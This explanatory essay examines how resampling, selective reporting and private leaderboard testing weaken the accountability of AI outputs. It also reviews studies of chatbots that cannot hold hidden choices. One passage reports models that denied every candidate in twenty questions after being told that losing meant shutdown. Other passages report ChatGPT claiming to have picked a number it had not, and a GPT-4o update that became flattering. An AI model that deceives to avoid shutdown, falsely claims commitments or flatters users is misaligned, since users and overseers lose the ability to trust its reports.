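# Making AI claims accountable when outputs can be freely resampled

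## How repeated sampling weakens an AI's claims

Resampling means asking an AI system the same or nearly the same question again to get a new answer. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text partly by chance, so ten requests can produce ten different answers, called samples. The operator, meaning the company or person running the system, can read all ten and publish the one they prefer.

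In best-of-n sampling, an operator produces n outputs and presents only the best. This is an ordinary way of getting better work out of a model, but it can mislead when somebody treats the presented answer as evidence of how good the model is or whether the answer is true. A reader who sees one correct forecast usually cannot tell whether it was the only forecast or the best of fifty. Readers have the same problem when a chatbot company replaces an answer without telling them that an earlier one existed (silent regeneration), and when a researcher chooses which attempts to publish based on how they turned out (selective reporting). In each case the reader doesn't know the attempt count, which is the total number of outputs from which the reported one came.

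### How a model draws an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. At temperature T, a token with score z has a probability proportional to e^(z/T). Suppose the only candidates are "yes" and "no", and "yes" scores one point higher. The draw gives "yes" 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1, and 62% at 2. Near zero, it almost always gives the higher-scoring token.

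Small differences early in a reply can grow as the text continues. A reply that opens with "yes" will usually go on to argue for yes, so when "yes" and "no" are about equally likely as the first word, resampling can produce two fluent essays that argue opposite sides. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation, but the operator can still resample by rewording the question, reordering the facts or adding an instruction, because each change produces a new set of probabilities.

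Drawing another short answer from a model takes seconds and costs cents or fractions of a cent in computing. If a lawyer asked an expert witness the same question ten times, the witness would remember the earlier answers and charge for the extra time. A model in a fresh conversation has no record of earlier draws unless the operator supplies them. Long runs, in which a model works for hours on a proof or a program, cost much more, which puts some limit on the number of draws.

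### What it takes to hold a speaker to a claim

When a television economist forecasts a recession by June, viewers know who made the forecast, and the broadcast preserves the exact words. With some effort, anyone can look up the economist's other forecasts, and a wrong one somewhat damages the economist's reputation. Holding a speaker to a claim requires an identifiable speaker, a fixed claim, a complete record and a consequence for error. The consequence can also be a score. Tournament organisers, for example, grade forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe.

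This picture fits the commitment view of assertion, a philosophical theory on which asserting something means taking on obligations to other people. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, traces one version to the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce, whose model case was the affidavit, in which someone goes before a magistrate and accepts penalties if the statement proves false. In Robert Brandom's version, an asserter owes reasons if someone challenges the claim, and also entitles others to rely on it in their own claims. Shapiro finds Brandom's version easier to defend, because a person can accept a penalty for being wrong ("I'll eat my hat if Smith isn't guilty") without obviously owing anyone reasons.

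MacFarlane (2005), in *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, lists three commitments a person might make by asserting something: to withdraw the claim if someone shows it to be untrue, to justify it if properly challenged, and to accept responsibility if someone else acts on it and it turns out untrue. MacFarlane thinks everyone should accept the duty to withdraw, but suspects that the duty to justify generalises too far from the habits of philosophy seminars.

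An operator who silently regenerates an answer evades even that minimal duty, because they discard the earlier answer without conceding anything to anyone. Shapiro stresses that the obligations of an assertion stay in force until the speaker withdraws it, and withdrawing a claim means telling the people who heard it that it no longer stands.

It is less clear who the speaker is. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) make a serious case that chatbots themselves assert things. Chatbots are arguably meant, in part, to inform people. They shift between stating, asking and pretending, and they defend, explain and retract what they have written much as people do. The objections are that chatbots may not understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, keep track of what a listener knows, or fall under the norms of assertion.

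Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an asserter must be something that the agents it deals with can sanction, and that language models fail this test. Users can track a chatbot's reliability, and developers can retrain it on complaints, but there is little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for the chatbot. They compare it to a thermometer that recalibrates itself once enough people have pressed a button to report a wrong reading, which corrects the thermometer without punishing it. Deb Roy makes the related point, in a passage from *The Atlantic* reproduced by MIT News, that social, legal and reputational penalties "presuppose a continuous agent", one whose future can get worse because of what it said.

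Resampling further weakens the case that chatbots make assertions. A chatbot may stand by its statements within a single conversation, but a new sample may defend the opposite just as fluently. It is hard to see what would make either reply the model's real position, apart from how often each comes up.

A different approach treats the operator as the speaker and the model as a mouthpiece. Williams and Bayne trace it to Philip Nickel, whose example is a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The daughter speaks, but the request is the father's. Williams and Bayne object that in an ordinary chat with a general-purpose chatbot, no person is making the particular statement the way the father makes the request. They add that chatbots seem to do more than relay words, and that a proxy with real freedom to interpret would need the capacities in dispute. They propose instead that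 chatbots make "proto-assertions", similar to a toddler's "zoo!" in answer to a question about the day. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also rejects the mouthpiece view, arguing that a speaker owes the truth to a particular hearer and that assigning this obligation to the chatbot's owner leaves a responsibility gap. Löhr would rather broaden the notion of responsibility to cover the chatbot.

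Most of this dispute need not be settled yet for answers that somebody has selected. The objection that nobody vouches for the sentence is strong for a private chat but weak once an operator has read several samples, picked one and published it, because the operator is an identifiable person or company with a reputation to lose. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, a 2025 paper on legal personhood, describes a similar approach in law, where chatbots cannot speak in the legal sense and so either the user or the company is responsible for harm done by their words.

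An operator who publishes a model's output usually makes two claims. The first is the content, such as a forecast that a recession will begin by June. The second, which is implicit, is that the model typically gives this answer when asked. An operator who discarded other samples can fairly compare them to an author's discarded drafts when defending the first claim, since the operator now vouches for the forecast and will be right or wrong about it. The comparison doesn't support the second claim. If nine out of ten samples pointed to no recession, saying "the model predicts a recession" misleads readers even if a recession comes.

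### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.2 and n = 10, this is about 0.89. A system that fails 80% of the time can therefore produce a success on about 89% of questions if it gets ten tries at each, provided someone can recognise the successes.

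The easiest way to see how repeated sampling weakens evidence is with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two hypotheses. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a system is good, succeeding 60% of the time, or poor, succeeding 20% of the time.

| What the reader learns | Probability if good | Probability if poor | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try, one success | 0.60 | 0.20 | Good, 3 to 1 |
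| At least one success in ten hidden tries | 0.9999 | 0.89 | Good, 1.12 to 1 |
| Six successes in ten tries, all reported | 0.25 | 0.0055 | Good, 46 to 1 |
| Two successes in ten tries, all reported | 0.011 | 0.30 | Poor, 28 to 1 |

A reader who starts at even odds becomes 75% confident that the system is the good one after seeing a success from a single try, but only 53% confident after seeing a success chosen from ten tries. Ten tries contain far more information than one, but an operator could publish the same single success whether the system succeeded six times or twice, so the reader couldn't tell a strong result from a damning one.

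The mere suspicion of hidden tries causes much of the harm. If the reader thinks the operator is equally likely to have tried once or ten times, a reported success favours the good system by only about 1.5 to 1. An honest operator who tried once is therefore believed less because others hide their tries, and has good reason to want a way to prove how many tries were made.

Real tasks depart from the simple formula, because some problems are easier than others. An average success rate of 20% could mean a one-in-five chance on every problem. It could also mean certain success on a fifth of the problems and certain failure on the rest, in which case ten tries do no better than one. The formula therefore gives the most that resampling can achieve at a given average rate. Researchers measure the actual gain with what *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) calls coverage,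 the fraction of problems for which at least one of N samples is correct. (Coding benchmarks report the same quantity as pass@k.)

The gain is large in practice. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports a finding by Brown and colleagues that coverage rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples, across several kinds of task with checkable answers. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that the negative logarithm of the pass rate follows a power law in the number of tries. The pass rate therefore approaches 100% more slowly than it would if all the problems were equally hard, when the approach would be exponential. The slope was steeper for models with more training compute, so extra tries close the remaining gap faster for them.

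Selection can also apply to forecasters instead of answers. In an old swindle, a stockbroker writes to 1,024 strangers, telling half that a share will rise this week and half that it will fall. The next week the broker writes only to the 512 who received the correct prediction, and splits them again. After ten weeks, one person has seen ten correct predictions and has no reason to suspect that the other letters existed. Random guessing can also produce a perfect record. If 1,024 people guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, the expected number of perfect scores is 1,024 × (1/2)^10 = 1, and the chance of at least one is about 63%.

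With a language model, one person can run 1,024 such forecasters under separate account names and later show only the account that did well. Every forecast in that account may be dated, unaltered and complete, but readers don't have a list of all the accounts.

### Three uses of many samples

None of this makes it wrong to draw many samples. What matters is how the operator gets from the many to the one.

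Sometimes anyone can check the answer. If a computer has verified every step of a proof, the proof is valid whether the model found it on the first try or the ten-thousandth. Running a program against tests is a slightly weaker check, since the tests may miss a fault. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* gives the example of AlphaCode, which generated very large numbers of programs, filtered them by how they behaved and grouped the survivors into a small set of submissions. The survey cautions that more samples make it more likely that at least one is correct, but a person or program still has to pick it out. The number of attempts also still matters for judging the model's ability, because a valid proof found once in ten thousand tries is a poor reason to expect another soon.

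*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) proposes that, in high-stakes domains, an AI system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that the public can inspect and contest. Otherwise, it must return "Undetermined". How well this rule withstands resampling depends on the certificate. A proof settles its question, but a bundle of citations, which Jülich includes in an example of a certificate, is less conclusive because an operator can keep resampling until the system produces a persuasive bundle for the side the operator prefers.

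Where no check is available, an operator can combine the samples by a rule fixed in advance. The usual rule is a majority vote, which *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a standard companion to repeated sampling on tasks without verifiable answers. Voting can make a correct answer stronger evidence than a single try would, because failed samples count too. If the good and poor systems from the table each produce eleven independent samples, the right answer wins more than half the votes 75% of the time for the good system and about 1% for the poor one. A correct majority answer then favours the good system by about 65 to 1, against 1.12 to 1 for a correct answer picked out of ten.

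In effect, the model and the voting rule form a new system, and anyone can measure how often that system is right. Best-of-n is just as harmless when a fixed program picks the output and the operator states n. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* compared a trained scorer with majority voting under these conditions, giving each method the same computing budget. The rule must also specify when to stop. Some voting schemes stop sampling once a clear majority emerges, which is fine if the operator set the threshold beforehand. But an operator who reruns the whole vote because they dislike the winner is again choosing the output themselves.

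The remaining use is choosing at will, where the operator reads the samples and publishes a favourite without following a declared rule. Only this use undermines the claim itself, and it does so most on questions that nobody can check yet, such as forecasts, or check easily, such as legal and medical judgements. An answer that a model gives one time in twenty has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in sixty samples. An operator can therefore get almost any answer that the model occasionally produces within a few minutes, and the published answer reflects what the operator wanted.

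A commitment fixes an answer before the outcome is known, so that nobody can change it unnoticed. An operator can make one by publishing a hash of the answer, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes and does not reveal the text. The operator publishes the answer later, and anyone can check that it matches the hash (commit-reveal). But a commitment does not limit the number of attempts, so an operator can publish one hash for "yes" and another for "no", then reveal whichever answer proved right.

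## Chatbot answers that change when regenerated

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a person playing this game with a chatbot that claims to have an object in mind. When the person gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits all its earlier answers. The person then presses the regenerate button, which draws a new reply to the same message. Sometimes the chatbot names a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

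If the chatbot had chosen an object at the start, regenerating its last reply would not have changed which object it named. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that it never chose one. It generated each answer to be consistent with the previous ones, each answer ruled out some objects, and the final reply named one of the objects that remained.

Consistency is weaker evidence of commitment in a chatbot than in a person. In a game of twenty questions, a person who answers without contradiction almost certainly had an object in mind, because improvising that well is hard. A model processes the whole transcript before every reply, so it can stay consistent with its earlier answers without having chosen an object. Similarly, if a chatbot writes that it has picked a number or reached a diagnosis, that number or diagnosis may not exist anywhere until the chatbot writes it down. Shanahan and colleagues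 note that the problem is easy to fix, for example by having the chatbot record its object in notes that the user can't see.

### Can newer models hold a hidden choice?

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was one particular number. They ran 200 separate conversations for each number. If a model really picks a number, "yes" is the right answer for exactly one of the ten, so its "yes" rates across the ten questions should add up to 1. For eleven models the total was below 0.05, because they almost always answered "no". One version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had a total close to 1, at 1.085, but this seems to have been luck, since the same version's total was 2.18 when choosing from three numbers and 0.08 when choosing from twenty.

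The same researchers also played a long guessing game with GPT-4o, which contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average. When they told the model its object at every step and supplied the correct rankings of objects by size, weight and so on, it still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games, compared with 173 without that help. Many of the contradictions must therefore have come from bad comparisons, so the result is weaker evidence about hidden choices than it seems.

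In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test by having a model host a game of Hangman. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the clues so far. To pass, a model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the rest. Four open-weight models passed 2% to 12% of the time when given only the public conversation, and 82% to 98% when also given their private reasoning from earlier turns. In a second game, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, pass rates ranged from 16% to 82% even with the earlier reasoning.

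They also prove that a model limited to the public conversation cannot do what the game requires. Suppose two words still fit the clues, and the correct reply to the next guess depends on which one is the secret. The model's input is the same in both cases, so its reply probabilities are also the same and can't be right for both words. They show this failure in an example from Google's Gemini 3, recorded in November 2025. In the summary of the model's reasoning, the secret word was GALAXY on the first turn. On the next turn the user guessed A, and the model replied that there was no A, because the secret word in its reasoning was now JUNGLE.

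Writing the choice down helps but doesn't guarantee honest answers. Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026, *Lying to Win*) designed a version of twenty questions in which the model had to name its chosen object in a labelled field of every reply. They then copied the conversation and asked about a different remaining candidate in each copy. With nothing at stake, none of the three models ever denied all the candidates. When the instructions said that losing meant being shut down, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied them all in 27% of games and Qwen-3-235B in 42%, while GPT-4o still never did. Someone with the full log could at least compare those denials with the object named earlier.

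Consumer products still had the problem in late 2026. On 26 November, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, played five games of Bulls-and-Cows with ChatGPT's voice mode as host. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, after each guess, says how many digits are right and how many are in the right place. ChatGPT said it had picked a number in every game, but by the seventh turn no number fit all its answers. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the researchers guessed it, ChatGPT said only two digits were in the right place. At the end of four games, it named a number that contradicted at least four of its own answers, and in the other it said it had forgotten the number.

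Five games on one account are a small sample, but the same paper also includes more general simulations. In these, a host that has no number but always gives a possible answer produces games averaging 5.92 guesses, the same as an honest host, so a player can't tell the two apart from the results. A host that always picks the answer leaving the most numbers open is just as consistent, but its games average 8.37 guesses.

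Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a fix based on commit-reveal. A server picks the number, publishes a hash before the first guess, scores the guesses with ordinary code and reveals the number at the end. The server hashes the number together with a random string, called a salt, because otherwise a player could hash all 27,216 possible numbers and look for the match. A forecast of "yes" or "no" also needs a salt, because otherwise anyone could find the answer by hashing both words.

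Language models' inability to keep a secret may not be permanent. Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that some newer developer interfaces keep a model's reasoning between turns, so the model can store a choice there. But the user still has to take the provider's word that the choice was there from the start.

### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so regenerating a reply should give the same text every time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab reported giving the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, until they gave Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens,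 New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, so replies with different wording don't necessarily make different claims.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation to how servers batch requests, rather than to the common explanation that the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order. Servers process requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other users' requests can slightly change the scores behind an answer. When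 two tokens have almost equal scores, that can change which one ranks first and therefore the text that follows.

The company rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies then came out identical. This made the system slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the approach into SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

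Exactly repeatable answers would help with accountability, because an auditor could rerun the same prompt on the same model, software and hardware to check that they produced a published answer. This check wouldn't show how many differently worded prompts the operator had tried first.

### What the user and the reader can see

When someone presses regenerate in ChatGPT, a new reply replaces the old one on the screen, but the product has generally kept the old reply and shown a counter such as "2/3" with arrows for moving between versions. This counter gives the user a partial count of attempts, since it covers only that point in that conversation. Someone who asks the same question in twenty new chats will get twenty replies with no counter on any of them.

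A screenshot shows much less than the user can see. Whoever took it can crop out the counter for regenerated answers, and it usually doesn't show earlier messages that steered the model, standing instructions in the user's settings, other chats, or the exact version of the model. Chat logs offered as evidence in court can have the same gaps.

A screenshot of a chatbot's answer can mislead even if nobody regenerated the answer. A post on John D. Cook's blog describes two colleagues who asked their own ChatGPT accounts essentially the same question, whether a developer could make OpenAI's models reason for longer. One colleague got the answer that it was impossible, and the other got an explanation of how to do it. Either could have shared a genuine screenshot of the only answer they received. The post lists possible causes, including the wording, personal settings, conversation history, and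 factors users can't see, such as hidden instructions and software that routes requests to different models.

A provider can also resample out of users' sight, by drawing several replies and displaying one, or it can change the model itself. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become absurdly flattering and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The model kept the name GPT-4o throughout. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle.

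Somebody who asked for an opinion of their business plan in mid-April, on 27 April and again in mid-May could have received answers from different versions under the same model name. Huang and colleagues' number-guessing test of three dated GPT-4o releases from 2024 shows how far versions can differ. The May and November releases never produced a "yes" for any number, while the August release had a "yes" total of 1.085. Developers can often request a dated release, but ordinary chat users usually can't, and even developers find it hard to check which model an interface is serving. Once a provider retires a version, nobody outside the company can rerun it to check an old answer.

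### Does seeing its first answer make a model more accountable?

One possible remedy is to keep the first answer in view, so that the model has to stand by it or openly change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing its first answer affects how readily a model changes its mind. They asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, gave it advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and then asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. The model could see its first answer in half the conditions, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". The main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions.

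Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The table gives the rates when the advice opposed the first answer.

| Model | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
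| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

The blank-advice conditions are the closest to pressing regenerate, since the model gets no new information between its two answers. GPT-4o changed its answer 35.2% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 0.7% of the time when it was visible, although seeing the first answer gave it no more reason to be confident.

An accountable speaker should withdraw a claim when the evidence against it is strong enough, and otherwise keep it. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with an ideal reasoner who combines the model's initial confidence with the adviser's stated accuracy. When the advice was blank and Gemma's answer was hidden from it, its confidence matched the ideal reasoner's almost exactly on average. When the answer was visible, its confidence was too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is stubbornness because nothing had happened to justify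 the increase.

When Gemma received opposing advice and couldn't see its first answer, it changed its answer too readily and its confidence ended up 0.30 too low. When it could see its first answer, its confidence was 0.09 too high, which is closer to the ideal. Gemma gave the disagreement too much weight in both conditions, but seeing its own answer raised its confidence, which happened to offset much of the error. GPT-4o got little of this benefit, with confidence 0.31 too low in one condition and 0.25 too low in the other.

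Two further experiments help explain the effect. When the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and planted a wrong first answer, Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying. The effect disappeared when they told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. Gemma then changed the answer in 31.3% of cases when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible.

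*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models and found that the bias towards earlier choices depended heavily on the prompt and might be weaker in larger models. The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then shifted its stated opinion to match.

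Showing a model its first answer mostly makes it less likely to change that answer, at least on questions like these. This is a reason to be careful about what goes into the prompt, but a poor argument against keeping records, which are for the people who rely on the system. The operator can log the first answer before anyone can select or replace it, ask the model again without showing it that answer, and let readers compare the two. If the model needs to examine the earlier answer, the Gemma result suggests presenting it as another model's work.

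### Letting models revise their answers

The obvious objection to logging first answers is that they are often worse than later ones. A model may do better after searching for sources, reasoning for longer or having a user point out its mistakes. The post on John D. Cook's blog describes generic first answers from ChatGPT that seemed off, and profoundly different ones after pushback. Holding a model to its first answer would discard these improvements.

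An operator can still revise an answer after logging it. Newspapers print corrections, and Wikipedia keeps every old version of an article while showing readers the latest. An operator could likewise show the revised answer as the current one and keep the first answer available, with the time and reason for the change. This would also meet the minimal duty to withdraw a claim openly.

Readers could also use the log to check whether revision helps. Suppose a system gets 60 of 100 first answers right, then revises 20 of the 100, correcting 15 wrong answers and making 5 right ones wrong. Its final score is 70, and readers can see where the gain came from. An operator who publishes only the final answers might be hiding a system that changes its answers at random, or one that improves only when a person who already knows the answer keeps objecting.

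The log should include whatever prompted a revision, because a reader who sees only that the model "reconsidered" can't tell whether it found a mistake or gave way to a user who disagreed. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, some of the opposing advice came from an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50%, which is no better than a coin toss on a two-way question, so an ideal reasoner would ignore it. With its first answer hidden, Gemma still switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

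An operator can still get around the log by trying a question privately until a good answer appears, and only then asking it in the logged system. The "first answer" on record would be genuine and unaltered, but the operator would have carefully chosen it. To prevent this, the operator would have to log every run from the moment the question exists, or someone else would have to ask the question.

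## Chatbot leaderboards and privately tested models

Companies can apply best-of-n to whole models as well as to answers. A company that has trained 27 versions of a chatbot can have the public compare each one with rival chatbots, then release the version that scores highest. The best-known site for these comparisons is Chatbot Arena, where volunteers vote on pairs of chatbot answers. The research group LMSYS launched the site in May 2023. It later became a company called LMArena and is now called Arena.

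### How votes become ratings

A visitor to the site writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, the visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad, and learns the models' names only after voting. The site chooses both models, so visitors can't favour a familiar brand and companies can't pick weak opponents.

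Arena rates chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rate players in sports and online games. The model accounts for the strength of each chatbot's opponents, whereas ranking by share of votes won would favour chatbots that happened to meet weak ones. It gives each chatbot a strength β, and the probability that chatbot i beats chatbot j is 1/(1 + e^(βj − βi)). Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts each to a rating of about 1,000 + 174β. A chatbot rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 10 points above should win about 51%.

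### Meta's 27 private models

Companies can also enter unreleased models under codenames. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies tested many such models at once and published only the score of the one they released. Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after suspecting that Arena was showing Cohere's models to voters too rarely.

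Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes, so the researchers looked for them on the site itself. Between January and March 2025, they ran a script that prompted models for their names and developers, collecting 5,864 contests. This didn't affect the ratings, because Arena discards votes when a response reveals a model's identity. On the main leaderboard, the researchers attributed 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They attributed another 16 on the leaderboard for image questions to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, bringing its total to 43.

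These counts are approximate. Two of the 27 models attributed to Meta were identified from a single reply each, and such replies can be wrong. For example, some of Arena's own experimental systems replied that they were ChatGPT. The true totals could be higher, because fourteen other codenamed models never gave a usable answer. They could also be lower, because two codenames can refer to the same model, and Cohere did enter one model twice.

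### How much the best of 27 gains

A rating based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues calculate that a rating has a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes against evenly matched opponents, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Suppose a company enters several equally good models, each with a true rating of 1,300 and 3,000 votes. On average, the highest of 10 independent, normally distributed measurements is 1.54 standard errors above the true value, and the highest of 27 is 2.00 above. The expected top rating is therefore about 1,310 with 10 models and 1,313 with 27.

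Real variants differ in quality, so the company also gains by finding a better one. In the table's second case, the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, an illustrative figure from Singh and colleagues.

| Expected gain over the average variant, in points | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good variants (all luck) | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Differing variants, total | 18 | 32 | 42 |
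| Part due to a better model | 16 | 29 | 38 |
| Part due to luck | 2 | 3 | 4 |

When the variants differ this much, nine-tenths of the gain reflects voters' real preference for the chosen model, and the rest is luck. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain a bias and point out that it persists however many votes are collected. They are right if the rating is meant to describe a company's typical model. If it is meant to show how much voters like the model on offer, only the tenth due to luck is an error.

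The gain from testing many variants depends heavily on how much their scores vary. In the paper's main simulation, testing 20 variants raised the expected top score by about 50 points, which implies a spread of roughly 27 points. Another simulation showed that a company whose models were weaker on average could overtake a stronger rival by testing several when the rival entered only one. But the researchers chose the spread and couldn't see the scores of Meta's private models, so nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how much Meta gained.

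"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports two small tests on the live Chatbot Arena site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The ratings of the identical copies had error margins of about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain their 17-point gap. A company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still gains from the noise. The 38-point gap between the two 32B versions is about twice its standard error and probably reflects a real difference in what voters liked.

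Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so testing many of them can give a company fewer real chances at a high score than their number suggests. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) estimate that on benchmarks with a fixed set of questions, 27 related variants may call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders don't know how many variants were tested or how similar they are, so the proposed method calculates, for each level of similarity, how many hidden attempts there could be with a published lead still statistically convincing. Of the 394 leads they checked between neighbouring models on another leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 were too small to be statistically convincing even with no hidden attempts.

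### Choosing a model and choosing an answer

When a company picks one model out of 27 and releases it, every user gets that model and anyone can test it again, so new votes will gradually correct a lucky rating. A forecast or medical opinion that an operator picks out of twenty answers isn't corrected this way. It stays as published, and the next user may get any of the other nineteen.

Selecting a model also takes much longer than selecting an answer, because each attempt needs a trained variant and thousands of volunteer votes. Companies with more models and more access to the site can therefore make more attempts than a university laboratory. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories in the three months they collected data.

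Selection also favours whatever traits win votes. A variant that writes long, cheerful answers may beat a more accurate one, and more voting won't correct this if voters keep preferring such answers.

### The Llama 4 Maverick that nobody could download

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. In its launch announcement, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, Meta promoted a model called Maverick and mentioned that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on LMArena. The version that developers could download was different.

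After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers in these contests were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version was customised to appeal to voters. It then ranked the downloadable Maverick, which placed below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

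Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. It had some defence. The leaderboard entry was labelled "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. But a reader of the launch announcement would reasonably have taken the score as evidence about the model Meta was giving away.

The two Mavericks were different models, so the drop to 32nd place doesn't measure how much a company gains by testing 27 variants. The experimental version's score of 1,417 may have been entirely accurate, but Meta had attached it to the wrong product. Collecting more votes for the experimental version, however many, would not have revealed this.

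### Arena's reply

Arena first responded to *The Leaderboard Illusion* by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so companies can't just report their highest score from testing. Willison was disappointed by this response, which did not address the paper's main point that a company can choose which model to release after seeing all the scores. If the company releases its highest-scoring model, Arena publishes that score.

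In a longer reply, Arena argued that helping companies find the model people like best is a good use of a benchmark. It estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this boost would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. The formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives an upper bound of 17.7 points for 50 identical models, and the exact average is about 14. The two sides are therefore close on luck, and mostly disagree about whether the larger gain from choosing among different models is a distortion or an improvement.

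Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. Singh and colleagues say they learned only in discussions with Arena that began in November 2024 that some providers were testing several variants. Arena promised to "explicitly state" that all providers may test several variants, which suggests that its earlier policy was unclear on this point.

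### The rules since 2025

In its reply, Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after release, if the model's developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The "preliminary" tag that Arena introduced on 18 September 2025 covers more models. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the tag applies to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, until the model has enough new votes.

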